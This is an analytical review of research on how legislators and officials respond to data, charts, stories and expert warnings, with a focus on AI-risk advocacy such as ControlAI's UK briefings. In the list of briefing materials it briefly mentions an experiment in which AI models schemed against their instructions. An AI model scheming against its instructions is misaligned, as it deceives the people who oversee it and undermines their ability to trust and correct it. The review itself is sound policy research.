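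Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, describe an experiment with more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to send each office one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails came in three pairs, with one email in each pair stressing economics and global competition and the other stressing ethics. In the first pair, one email told a story about growing competition between the US and China, and the other told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The second pair offered neutral facts with fact sheets, which Schiff and Schiff call expert information. The control pair only described the think tank and linked to its website.

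An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others.

Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories and expert information worked equally well. The six-point difference between their percentage increases over the control group is no reason to prefer stories. With a control rate of 10%, that difference would be 0.6 percentage points. With about 2,400 offices receiving each kind of email, chance would produce a gap of at least one percentage point about three times in ten, even if the two were equally effective.

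All the emails came from the same organisation, so differences in source can't explain the results. But the expert information consisted of facts rather than experts' judgment that a harm was likely, and the experiment did not compare a chart with text. It shows that facts and stories both attract attention, but provides little evidence about trend charts and expert warnings.

Clicks also don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. People click before they have read the material, and a legislator who opposes AI regulation may click to find out what its supporters are saying. Often, an assistant may click instead of the legislator. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but someone can attend without changing their opinions.

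Schiff and Schiff report that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more with the emails, and they point out that the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI also engaged more. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about economics, regardless of the legislator's party.

*Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022) reports an experiment in which Jonathan Purtle and colleagues emailed state legislators about policies to deal with child maltreatment and other harmful childhood experiences. Local economic data made Democrats more likely to open the emails but had no such effect on Republicans.

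### Policy briefs with data or stories

In 2011 Ross Brownson and colleagues published a test of policy briefs, which are short research summaries for decision-makers. They sent state policymakers briefs about cancer prevention, some built around data and others around a story. Readers rated how likely they were to use the brief on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages for both kinds were between 3.3 and 3.4, according to a systematic review, *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*. Legislators and legislative staff answered differently, so these averages may not describe either group well.

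People's accounts of how they use research can also differ from what they do. The review describes a trial in which Dobbins and colleagues sent health departments research on how to promote healthy body weight in children. After 18 months, the departments reported no significant change in how far research had informed a recent decision, but those that received messages tailored to them had adopted significantly more policies and programmes supported by evidence.

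Brownson later worked on a study of state legislators and cancer. He advised advocates to tell a compelling story through a person the legislator respects, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Legislators who prioritize fighting cancer more likely to base decisions on research* (2016). This may be good advice, but it combines the story with the messenger, so a campaigner who succeeds with it won't know which mattered.

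Experiments with briefs often can't isolate the effect of a particular format. *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* describes one brief that stressed lives saved and told the stories of real young people, and another that stressed money saved and gave only data. A legislator who preferred one of them might have liked its argument or its format. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, a trial about obesity, some briefs used "risk framing", which can mean frequencies, percentages or graphs, so comparing them with ordinary briefs can't show the effect of graphs alone.

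### Climate negotiators and three versions of a chart

The experiment that comes closest to testing graph format on officials took place at COP21, the UN climate conference in Paris in 2015. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 people there. About half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation, and most of the rest were other policymakers.

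The interviewers first asked how much warmer the world would be in 2100 than before industrialisation if countries kept their emissions pledges. Each person gave a probability for each of four ranges: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. The interviewers then described one possible path for global emissions, showed a chart of 30 climate models' projections for it, and asked for the four probabilities again, this time assuming that emissions followed that path.

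Every version of the chart had a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the average. About a third of the participants saw only the box. Another third also saw a dot for each model whose prediction fell outside it, and the rest saw a dot for every model.

Most people moved towards the models' forecast, but not very far. About 19% adopted it almost exactly, 61% moved in its direction, and 18% did not change their answers. The participants' average distance from the forecast, on the researchers' measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, fell by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32.

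The version with a dot for every model worked best. For any given temperature range, people who saw it were roughly 12 to 19 percentage points more likely, depending on the analysis, to move closer to the forecast than people who saw only the box. The version with dots only for outlying models did no better than the plain box. Participants found all three about equally credible, but rated the version with every dot slightly more informative than the plain box.

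This result is weaker than it first appears. Bosetti and colleagues measured movement towards the forecast in four ways, and showing every model had a statistically significant advantage in only one. The advantage also did not appear for the range above 4°C. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 113 business students preparing for a simulated climate negotiation, the format made no significant difference. However, the students moved closer to the forecast than the policymakers did, although the two groups' initial estimates had been similar. A chart that works well in tests on students may therefore work less well on officials.

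Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone who isn't a climate scientist and has no private information about the models should adopt the forecast. They offer several reasons why policymakers did not. The policymakers were more confident than the students in their first estimates. Negotiators, who stayed further from the forecast than other policymakers did, may have been reluctant to contradict their country's position. Some people may also have doubted that emissions would follow the path in the question and let that doubt influence their answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish these people from those who rejected the climate models.

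Everyone saw a chart, so the experiment can't show whether a chart persuades officials better than a sentence. The charts also showed a range of predictions for one year, not a trend. An AI forecast for officials could usefully show the separate estimates as well as the overall range, so that readers can see how many estimates agree.

### When politicians misread unwelcome figures

The COP21 participants had to judge an uncertain future, but in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave politicians an easier task with only one right answer. In November 2014 they emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. The councillors first said whether they thought public bodies or private companies were better at providing public services, which Danish politicians argue about constantly. Later they saw made-up figures about two suppliers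 of a service and had to say which performed better.

In two of the experiments, some councillors saw the suppliers labelled A and B, and others saw them labelled public and private. The figures took some effort to read but clearly favoured one supplier. When the labels showed which supplier was public, councillors tended to misread figures that contradicted their opinions about outsourcing.

A third experiment varied how much evidence councillors saw, while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. Councillors relied more on their existing opinions when they saw more evidence. Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought more evidence would make the right answer harder to deny. Perhaps more figures give motivated readers more chances to find one that seems to support the answer they prefer. The researchers found largely similar patterns among 1,006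 members of the Danish public.

In Nyhan and Reifler's temperature experiment on members of the public, even strong Republicans read an unwelcome line graph correctly, although many still rejected the broader conclusion. The Danish councillors, by contrast, misread the displayed facts. The Danish figures were harder to read than a rising line, which may explain part of the difference. Officials can easily see that METR's line rises, but working out what a time horizon measures takes more effort, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning.

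In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians were more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce this bias. Asking politicians to justify their judgments made them rely more on their prior attitudes and less on the information. Politicians defend their positions as part of their job, so they may treat a request for reasons as a request to make their usual case. A committee that questions members closely about an AI chart may therefore improve their arguments without helping them read the chart more accurately.

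Two of the researchers on the Danish study, Dahlmann and Petersen, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they write that few Danish politicians could stay credible enough to win elections if they kept denying clear evidence. A survey that lasts a few minutes can't detect this pressure from voters, journalists and opponents.

### When evidence changes decisions

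Other experiments have found that evidence affects what officials do. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2020), Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They found that mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research and changed their beliefs when they learned them. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

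Max Crowley and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that matches researchers with legislators' offices, in an experiment with 96 offices in the US Congress. Offices in the programme came to value research more as a way to understand issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of research. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that an earlier pilot with ten offices led to 79 requests for briefings, speakers, policy analysis and other evidence. These offices were getting answers to their own questions rather than unexpected emails.

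*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) found that briefing state legislators on pending bills affected which bills they supported. Zelizer was working for a group of legislators in a Southern state, and he describes his method in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He met about 75 members and briefed each on four bills, which he chose at random from a set of 16. This let him compare the positions members took on bills he had briefed them about with those they took on the others.

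Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers changed their beliefs more when a programme had beaten their expectations than when it had fallen short, and that they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If the same is true of risks, a reassuring AI forecast may influence officials more than an alarming one, and they may overlook the wide uncertainty around both.

These results are compatible with the Danish ones because the settings were so different. Baekgaard and colleagues deliberately chose a subject that councillors felt strongly about. Few mayors feel strongly about reminder letters, which are cheap and can be introduced without a political fight. The American programmes gave officials evidence through people they could question, and Zelizer worked for a group the legislators already knew. The researchers also measured different things. A councillor loses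 nothing by misreading a table in a survey, but a legislator who misunderstands a bill may have to defend a bad vote.

An official deciding whether to pay for more testing of AI models may act on METR's chart, much as the mayors acted on the study of reminder letters. But an official who has already taken a public position on regulating AI companies is more likely to interpret the chart to fit that position, as the Danish councillors did with their data.

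### How partisanship on AI might change the results

When Schiff and Schiff sent their emails, few legislators had a party position on AI to defend. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of the same legislatures, conducted between late 2021 and early 2022. The survey received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. The people who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Only about 43 of them were Democrats, so the percentages for that party are rough.

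| Legislators' answers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The parties were about equally worried about AI in general and equally likely to say it was better to start regulating now than to wait. They disagreed about how governments should regulate and about uses of AI that touched on older disputes, such as policing.

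Votes in state legislatures followed a similar pattern. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties. It required employers to tell job applicants if AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* also found that Democrats and liberal legislators were more likely to support bills to protect consumers from AI. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties' opportunity to cooperate on AI has narrowed since 2022.

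The survey also asked legislators whom they would listen to on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, by one standard deviation, and ranked academics slightly lower. But when asked specifically about ethical and social issues, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups, and both ranked them third on security and economic competition.

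Academics may therefore be able to reach both parties if they speak about particular problems. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on the use of AI in insurance had no academic witnesses and passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill to restrict facial recognition had six, all in favour, and won some Republican support. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the insurance industry strongly opposed the first bill, while the police and other users of facial recognition were divided on the second.

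The Danish experiments suggest that if AI becomes a more partisan issue, officials will read trend charts less accurately when the charts seem to support the other side. The name of the organisation behind a chart could have the same effect as the labels "public" and "private" had on the councillors. More charts might then make the problem worse.

Expert warnings would face a similar difficulty, but it would depend more on who signed them. Republicans were more willing to listen to companies, so a warning from the heads of AI companies might reach some legislators who would pay less attention to professors. This is a guess, because the survey asked whom legislators would listen to, not whom they would believe, and it took place before the best-known company leaders signed the extinction statement. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that legislators deferred to academics partly because AI's risks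 were still vague and unknown, and they expect those risks to feel more concrete as the technology develops.

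## What legislative staff say they use

Politicians saw the evidence directly in most of these experiments, but in a legislature an assistant often sees it first and decides whether the politician will see it. Researchers have interviewed these assistants about what they use, and AI advocates have written about briefing them.

### Who receives the evidence

A US congressional office typically has a chief of staff, a legislative director, legislative assistants who each cover several subjects, and legislative correspondents, in descending order of influence. Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He recalls in Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that he mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, and that staff introduced him to only two members of Congress.

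In a congressional office, one or two assistants usually handle science, often without scientific training. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a former Senate staff member, describes the job in Issues in Science and Technology's *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (2025). She trained as a fisheries biologist, but her office gave her subjects ranging from clean energy to toxic waste sites. She had back-to-back meetings and little time to think about any of them. One legislative assistant told her that people came in all day with supposed crises and 95% of the time they weren't telling the truth.

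British legislators have fewer staff. According to García Martínez (2025, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*), members of the House of Commons (MPs) have three to five staff, many of whom mainly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that the recipes were not very good. Most of the legislators she met knew AI only from occasional use of chatbots.

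The main advantage of a trend chart over an expert warning is that a sceptic can check the data. Legislative staff don't have time to do that, so they have to ask someone they trust.

### Whom staff ask

Kirshenbaum interviewed chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants about where they get scientific information. Nearly all gave more weight to party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists than to universities, think tanks and non-profits. None would call a scientist first. Experienced staff relied on contacts they had built over years, while newer staff turned to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, or searched the internet. METR and the Center for AI Safety are both non-profits, so legislative staff would probably give their material more weight if it came through committee staff.

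American University's *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers* (2019) gives a more flattering picture, reporting that most policymakers think highly of universities, scientific societies and government laboratories. The university's researchers interviewed 22 members of Congress and 20 staff, and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The two accounts are compatible, since an assistant can respect universities and still phone a lobbyist who always answers. But all of the guide's interviewees had agreed to talk to a science organisation, and people who do that also tend to speak well of science.

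Kirshenbaum's *Left out of the Room Where it Happens* (2024) describes 26 interviews from 2022, although her later essay counts 30. Only eight of the 26 interviewees were current or recently departed staff. She found people by asking interviewees to recommend acquaintances, and people found this way may rely on friends for information more than their colleagues do.

Some experimental evidence supports the importance of personal contact. In the congressional trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, offices that met researchers later introduced bills that made more use of research than comparison offices did. Guillot-Wright and Oliver (2022), who observed 24 of those meetings, report in *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation* that the comparison offices received material by email, such as a policy brief. Because both groups received research, the programme's advantage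 probably came from the meetings and the follow-up.

### Deciding on a position and defending one

*Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between substantive use of science, where an office uses research to decide on a position, and strategic use, where it uses research to defend a position it has already taken. Between November 2017 and February 2019, the researchers interviewed 58 congressional staff who covered energy, natural resources and science. They also surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year in Congress as fellows.

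Staff said scientific information was relevant to more than 90% of the issues they worked on, according to a summary in Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*. They used it more often strategically than substantively. They faced more obstacles when their office had not yet decided. They lacked time, didn't know whom to contact, had trouble finding or getting the information, and found it poorly presented.

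Akerlof and colleagues had predicted this pattern based on who supplies the information. When an issue divides the parties, advocacy groups bring each side research that supports it. On less divisive issues, evidence is more likely to change an office's position but harder to get, because the office has to find it itself.

The fellows faced fewer obstacles than the other staff, but Akerlof and colleagues report in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* that the fellows used science strategically in almost exactly the same proportion. Better understanding made science easier to use without changing what offices used it for. Teaching staff to read a logarithmic axis might help them use METR's chart correctly, but many would still use it to defend a position they already held.

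When Wasil visited in 2023, most offices had no settled view on AI, and many staff were eager to learn the basics. Research by Akerlof and colleagues on subjects other than AI suggests that a chart or a warning had a better chance of shaping a position then than it will once the parties disagree about AI.

### Charts, numbers, examples and length

Staff have said little on record about charts. Kirshenbaum's essay quotes them on data and statistics but not on graphs, and the complaint about poor presentation in Akerlof's interviews could refer to graphs, jargon or length.

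Their comments on numbers are mostly unenthusiastic. One chief of staff told Kirshenbaum it was "really annoying" when scientists expected staff to rely on models and statistics, because scientists missed much of what was going on. A Republican staff member said, "Just data on a piece of paper doesn't always help you understand the implications." This objection applies to METR's chart, which shows how fast time horizons have grown but not what that means for a member's state or district. American University's interviewees repeatedly said they prioritized their constituents' concerns.

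The advice is to keep written material short. Wasil regretted writing a paper of more than 20 pages and wished he had brought a one-page summary from the start. Many staff also asked him for draft legislation, ideally a short version of his idea written like a bill.

A legislator also has to be able to repeat the argument. García Martínez found that legislators were reluctant to speak about a subject they couldn't explain to colleagues and constituents in their own words. She therefore preferred short lines such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that nobody programs an AI system's abilities line by line. Staff have the same problem, since most of their uses of science are forms of communication, such as speeches, hearings and press releases. More than half of the staff Akerlof and colleagues interviewed had difficulty communicating science.

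The sentence "AI can do tasks twice as long every seven months" would be more useful to a member than the chart it comes from, because the member can say it in a speech. But a member who can't explain whose working time the chart measures, or how often the AI succeeds, will struggle with follow-up questions.

García Martínez brought several kinds of evidence to her briefings:

- the list of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement
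- polls, including one in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release
- recent newspaper articles, which legislators often asked to keep
- comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards
- an experiment on AI models that schemed against their instructions, with a video of under two minutes

The numbers here are about voters, and the examples are about how AI systems behave. She mentions no chart of AI capabilities. Another advocate, Alon Torres, describes his four-page handout for congressional offices in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*. It starts with who is warning about AI and then covers how fast capabilities are growing.

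### Concern without action in Washington

Wasil had expected staff to dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction, but many found the risk plausible and some were already worried. He cautions that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell him if he had wasted their time. So he gave more weight to what they did afterwards, such as introducing him to colleagues or sending him their own drafts.

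The meetings achieved less by that measure. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted about four staff members, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and could help advance a bill. Many others were concerned and glad that somebody was working on the problem, but had no plans to work on it themselves. A warning can thus change what staff believe without leading to any action.

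In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts that a British legislator asked her halfway through a briefing, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She then began bringing up possible next steps earlier in her meetings.

### ControlAI's list of names

García Martínez compares two ways of opening a briefing. If she says that AI poses an extinction risk, the legislator asks how, and she has only her own authority to back the claim. If she instead says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for action on that risk, and hands over the list of names, the legislator reads it (one remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates") and then wants to know why these people are worried.

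She bases this comparison on her impressions and gives no count of how often each opening worked. Both openings are about extinction and neither includes a measurement, so the comparison is about who makes the claim.

By ControlAI's count, one in three of the legislators it had met had publicly backed its campaign by May 2025. This is better evidence than compliments after a meeting, since politeness alone seldom leads a politician to take a public position. It also shows that insiders can misjudge what will work, because several staff and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

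However, a legislator can sign the campaign statement without believing that AI could cause extinction. The statement says that eminent people have called the risk a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A legislator could sign because they agree with the security claim or want the government to keep its promise.

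The legislators were not a random sample either. ControlAI first sought out legislators interested in AI, then cold-emailed others and met those who accepted. A legislator who accepts a 45-minute briefing on AI risk is probably easier to persuade than one who ignores the email.

### A comparison with other British campaigns

In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement. Of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. They call the campaign among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and recommend that donors give it more money.

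Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and was founded partly by ControlAI staff. They disclose this and say that ControlAI could comment on a draft. They also chose which campaigns to include.

The campaign's headline rate of about 94 legislators a year includes MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the devolved legislatures, while two of the fastest other campaigns counted only MPs. The table uses the post's figures to compare MPs alone.

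| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI did no better than Zero Hour and much worse than the other two. This measure is harsh because more than half of ControlAI's briefings were for people who weren't MPs. It also started with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject, whereas the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. ControlAI's results are impressive for about three staff working on the UK Parliament, but they don't show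 that its method is unusually fast.

The briefings also can't explain all the signatures. ControlAI reports a little over 160 meetings, which would have produced about 80 signatures at a success rate of 48.5%. That means 40 or more of the 125 legislators probably signed before a meeting or without one. García Martínez writes that signatures came faster after the first 40 to 50 supporters, as they introduced colleagues and made joining feel safer. People they knew in Parliament may have influenced some later signatories more than Nobel laureates did.

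The campaign has led to some activity in Parliament. Supporters took part in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, though the Commons had not considered it when the post appeared. ControlAI has had about one documented meeting with ministers, compared with 530 for the AI industry and its supporters.

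### Blank stares at a moratorium

When the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff, it usually got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. The group also saw nothing it could do itself to help bring about a global moratorium.

This doesn't contradict ControlAI's results, because ControlAI's statement asks for regulation that the British government had already promised. García Martínez says the group began arguing for a prohibition as legislators came to understand the issue, and that some MPs were publicly calling for one by December 2025. Perhaps the milder request made legislators more open to a prohibition, or perhaps British legislators were more receptive than American staff. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* argued that it's still unclear whether pressing for a moratorium works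 better than seeking support for government testing of AI.

None of these advocates compared briefings that used a trend chart with briefings that used a list of names. ControlAI could do so by randomly assigning half its meetings to open with METR's chart and half with the list of names, then ending each with the same request. If it held 160 meetings and about half the legislators signed, the signing rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points or more to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

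## How expert warnings persuade and why they are discounted

A legislator who reads ControlAI's list of names learns that the signatories know the subject, that there are many of them, and that some seem to be speaking against their own interests. Each of these can make a warning more convincing but also gives a sceptic something to attack.

### What a warning can claim

In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto argue that warnings can mix claims about what is likely to happen (knowledge), why the listener should care (relevance) and what to do about it (action).

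METR's chart shows only what has already been measured, so it can't show human extinction. An expert can say that extinction might happen and describe how. An official who hears this doesn't have to work out why longer time horizons would be dangerous, because the expert has already drawn the conclusion.

But a warning also gives an official less to check. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to split what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks into premises and conclusions. About 76% of the arguments depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left out about a third of their claims about cause and effect and more than 40% of their value judgments. These percentages are approximate, because the language models inferred the missing premises by assuming that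 each speaker's argument was coherent. Still, speakers had time to explain themselves in these interviews. The extinction statement is much shorter, so an official who wants to test the reasoning behind it has to ask a signatory.

### Why some warnings of war convince officials

Meyer, De Franco and Otto's book *Warning about War* (2019) examines warnings about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. It compares three governments (the US, the UK and Germany) and three international organisations (the UN, the EU and the OSCE, a European security body). King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) reports that Meyer had noticed people often claiming after a disaster that leaders had ignored excellent warnings. The book's final chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, concludes that earlier research had counted too many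 warnings. Most analysts' reports were not presented as warnings, or they hedged the warning heavily or buried it in routine reporting.

Expertise alone was not enough to persuade officials. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), Meyer writes that the most effective warners tended to have a good record of earlier analysis and had won officials' trust through personal contact. They also knew what officials cared about, broadly shared their political outlook, and were willing to take professional risks. One of the most successful warnings his team found described how a conflict would affect domestic groups such as evangelical Christians and how it might lead to lost votes.

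Many AI scientists have the professional reputation but not the personal contact with officials. Their record is also mostly in building AI systems, not in predicting how those systems will affect society. They could build a forecasting record by making predictions about the next year or two that officials can check.

*What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) examines warnings about Darfur by Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's aid agency, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's senior humanitarian official in Sudan. Each was more persuasive at some times than at others, and with some organisations than with others. Success could depend on trying repeatedly, finding new channels and risking a career. Kapila took his warning to BBC Radio 4 in 2004.

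Officials also differ in the kind of evidence they trust. Meyer notes that foreign policy officials often trust secret intelligence from human sources more than expert judgment based on public information, while other decision-makers prefer indicators and economic models to expert judgment. METR's chart would probably persuade officials who prefer indicators more than an expert warning would.

These findings come from case studies, which can't separate the effect of personal trust from that of, say, a shared political outlook. All four conflicts studied took place, so the research is better evidence of why officials doubted warnings that came true than of how often they were right to doubt.

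### Interests and the cost of speaking

Most warnings that senior officials hear come with a request for government money. Meyer writes that officials are trained to look for the interest behind a claim and tend to suspect manipulation. With AI, they suspect company leaders, who may attract investors by describing their product as powerful enough to threaten humanity.

García Martínez says legislators sometimes raise this objection. She replies that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton give the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks. She adds that some AI company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly.

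Giving up a lot of money is good evidence that an expert is sincere, since people seldom do so for something they don't believe. It is weaker evidence that the expert is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Academics have interests too, such as research funding and public attention. An official who distrusts company leaders can disregard their signatures on the 2023 statement and consider whether the remaining ones, including Hinton's and Bengio's, are still convincing.

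### What stating expert agreement achieves

The best evidence on how the number of experts who agree affects persuasion comes from research on climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues recruited 10,527 people online. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, while others read a control message. Participants put the figure at about 85% on average before reading either message.

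The table shows the effects of the 97% message as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The last column shows the percentage of the control group that would score below the average person who read the message, if answers followed a bell curve. If the message had no effect, this would be 50%.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Share of control group below |
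|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believe. It changed people's own beliefs and worry only slightly, and the researchers found weak evidence that it had no effect on support for action. Nyhan and Reifler's temperature graph had a similarly narrow effect.

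A third group also read that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This did not further increase worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people had already guessed this figure fairly accurately, and that 88% may not be high enough to convince them. The sample was young and well educated, and the researchers think the message might have more effect on people who know less about climate science. The message did correct estimates more among people who lean right or distrust climate scientists, mainly because their estimates were less accurate to begin with.

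Consensus messages may also work indirectly. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which such messages made people think that more scientists agreed. This perception was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn linked to greater support for AI research. But these messages were about AI's benefits, and a message about danger is unlikely to work through hope.

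Campaigners who want to use this method for extinction risk have no figure like 97% to quote. The 2023 statement lists its signatories, but the list doesn't show what share of AI experts agree with them.

### How far AI experts disagree

In late 2025, Noetel and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The panel judged each risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. This tends to bring answers closer together, so the panel's judgment may understate how much the experts disagreed at the start.

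Podcast guests have no such reason to agree. Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effects on jobs and 26% for its effects on relationships. These figures show that prominent people are deeply divided, but they don't measure how the whole field divides, because the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of AI researchers and talkative guests can contribute several conclusions each.

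The two sides seldom disagree about current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligent AI, agree about what today's systems can do and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

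METR's chart might narrow their disagreement about speed, but it has no bearing on whether a failure would be recoverable.

Disagreement among experts is a poor reason to ignore a warning altogether. Suppose half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other half at zero. An official who can't tell which half is right should act as if the chance were about 5%. A 5% chance could easily justify cheap precautions such as more testing, although an expensive measure would need a stronger case.

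### False alarms and repeated warnings

Officials remember warnings about threats that turned out to be minor. Critics accused the British government of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, when the disease proved much milder than expected. Meyer suggests that this memory, along with plans designed for a flu epidemic, may partly explain why European officials underestimated the coronavirus in 2020.

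An official can learn little about the quality of a warning from one false alarm. If an expert warns of ten separate disasters that each have a 10% chance of happening, about nine won't happen, even if every warning was sound. An official can judge such an expert only over many warnings, and only if the expert stated probabilities. The 2023 statement gives no probability or date, so no event short of extinction could clearly prove it right or wrong. Meyer advises people who give warnings to be more precise about the likelihood, timing and scale of the harm.

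Repeating a warning often may also weaken its effect. In the 27-country test, the 97% message had a smaller effect on people who already knew it. But many of them already had more accurate beliefs and so had less to learn, which means the result doesn't necessarily show that they were tired of the message. The Darfur case suggests that someone who gives up after one warning may fail when a second or third would have succeeded.

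A person repeating a warning needs something new to add, such as a recent incident or a signatory the listener respects. Trend charts are easier to repeat, because each new AI model adds a point and gives METR a reason to show the chart again.

### Tests of AI warnings on the public

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. According to its abstract, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate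 harms than about catastrophe throughout.

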